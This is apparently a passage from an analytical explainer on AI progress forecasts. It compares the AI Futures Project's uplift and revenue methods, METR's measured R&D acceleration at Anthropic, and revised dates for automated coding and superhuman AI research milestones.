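METR's survey is a useful comparison because it asked the same people about several dates. Their median answers were 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, which imply that the gain above 1x doubles about every seven months. At that rate, going from 2x to 20x would take 29 months. Their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 implies a slower doubling time of 20 months, and the same rise would then take over seven years. Both these answers and Anthropic's rely on memory and guesswork.

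Epoch AI found a sign of growing uplift without relying on engineers' own reports. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and had language models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of contributors' days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates only as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently. The share of days above 24 hours also doesn't measure how fast a typical engineer's uplift is growing.

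### Where the 32x comes from

The full AI Futures Model doesn't assume a constant doubling time. For each level of AI capability, it combines the work of human engineers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour and derives the uplift from that total. The share of coding tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve as capability grows. The curve levels off above 100%, so AI can do every coding task once it reaches some finite level of capability. If it levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always be better at some important coding tasks, which the project considers unrealistic.

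Uplift grows almost exponentially at first, but its doubling time shortens as the milestone approaches. Automating another ten percentage points of tasks removes an eighth of people's remaining tasks when they still do 80% of the total, but half when they do only 20%. The model also accounts for changes in how fast capability grows, for instance because AI has begun to speed up AI research.

Three things determine this part of the model: the uplift today, how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and the level of capability at which AI can do them all. Forecasters set that level by extrapolating a trend in the horizon and revenue methods, but in the uplift method they enter how fast uplift is growing now and the model calculates the level. The uplift at the milestone is therefore an output of the model, with a median of 32x. Kokotajlo uses 20x in the simple version because the model ignores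 the possibility of using AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. If a company used AI for those tasks too, it might be able to manage without engineers at a somewhat lower uplift.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that forecasters can't tell from a speedup, however large, when a company could dismiss its engineers. If AI makes engineers 100 times as fast but can't do anything without their instructions, a company that dismisses them gets no software. The reader argued that evidence of AI working independently should therefore count for much more than evidence of speedups.

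The milestone could also arrive at a low uplift. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers and AI can replace them equally well at every task. Once the company runs enough AI to match them, it does as well with only the AI as with only the engineers. Both together are worth just 2,000 engineers, a 2x uplift in headcount. The model gives a much higher figure because it assumes that AI masters coding tasks at different times, and so is already far ahead of people on most tasks when it masters the last one. If that assumption is wrong, the uplift at the milestone is less certain than the project believes.

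### Twice the speed or twice the engineers

The August update describes coding uplift as a speedup, but earlier in 2026 the project wrote on the model's website that, by its median estimate, having AI was like having 1.6 times as many software engineers, along with the staff needed to coordinate them. One of the model's authors later corrected the figure to 1.8x in a comment, confirmed that it referred to headcount, and added that the equivalent speedup in the model is the square root of the headcount factor. An uplift of 1.8x is therefore a parallel labour acceleration, equivalent to a speedup of only 1.34x.

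The reader wrote a simplified version of the model, which METR (2026) mentions in its February progress report. That version also measures uplift in headcount, but converts headcount into speed with an exponent of 0.1 to 0.3 instead of 0.5. The same 1.8x headcount uplift would then give a speedup of 1.06x to 1.19x.

Mixing headcount factors with speedups could change the August forecast considerably. Anthropic's surveys, METR's trial and Greenblatt's estimate all concern speed or output, so Kokotajlo's present 2x is presumably a speedup. If the uplift at the milestone is still a headcount factor, 20x corresponds to a speedup of about 4.5x. The benefit (the speedup minus one) would then have to grow from 1 to 3.5, which would take nine months instead of 21 at five months per doubling.

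### Revenue, and how far the methods agree

The revenue method assumes that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue grows exponentially with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points, and the project expects the score to rise 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, then work out when capability will reach the corresponding score. They expect revenue growth to slow from the tenfold a year seen at Anthropic to between fivefold and sevenfold, so the next tenfold increase would take 14 to 17 months.

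Revenue is easier to observe than uplift but reflects coding ability less directly. It also depends on a company's profit margins and how much of its computing power it uses to serve customers, and the method does not model either explicitly.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, because he had chosen his parameters without calculating what dates they would produce. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three forecasts were independent. The authors admit that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters. In the full model, all three methods also share one projection of how fast capability will grow, so an error in it would move all three dates in the same direction.

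Halstead and Lifland also adjusted their model's results. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown errors in the model. He had done the same with an earlier model, which predicted a slightly stronger milestone for December 2028, and he still thinks his later date of 2030 was the better forecast. All these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible.

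### The November update

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of AI R&D at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

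Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of an effect this large by November at less than 4%.

By Greenblatt's formula, a 1.7x acceleration of overall progress requires a serial labour acceleration of about 3.7x. The simple August extrapolation would have predicted a coding uplift of only about 2.5x by then. But if AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, METR's range implies that AI makes overall progress between 1.2 and 2.4 times as fast, which corresponds to a labour acceleration of 1.7x to 8x. The lower end would fit the August forecast comfortably.

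The update is mostly about the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. The update uses several methods to estimate when this milestone will be reached.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
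| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's R&D at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Keeping only the AI Futures Model's trajectories that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |

Extrapolating uplift gives the latest date. Lifland and colleagues think it may be too late because the method ignores how automation will speed up further progress, though staff may also be overstating their uplift. The earliest date comes from the model, and adding one data point moves it later. If the model's trajectories must also show AI making progress 1.2 times as fast in May, the ones that remain grow more slowly than most of those that match only the November figure.

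All of the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Lifland's median was previously about 2030. The commentary *Quickly, There's No Time* agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of reaching this milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Partly because of Greenblatt's judgement, Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than the surveys implied.

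The August correction for Mythos Preview may have been a mistake for the same reason. It treated the model as a temporary jump ahead of the long-term trend, but METR's finding suggests that the trend had steepened. Without the correction, the surveys imply a doubling time of two months, and Kokotajlo's projected time from 2x to 20x would have been less than nine months.

However, this new evidence comes from a single company and is hard to interpret. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that every month, real work at OpenAI and Google falls further behind forecasts like the AI Futures Project's, but uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not published figures as detailed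 as OpenAI's. The two sets of evidence could therefore differ because the companies differ, or because METR and Naam measured different things.
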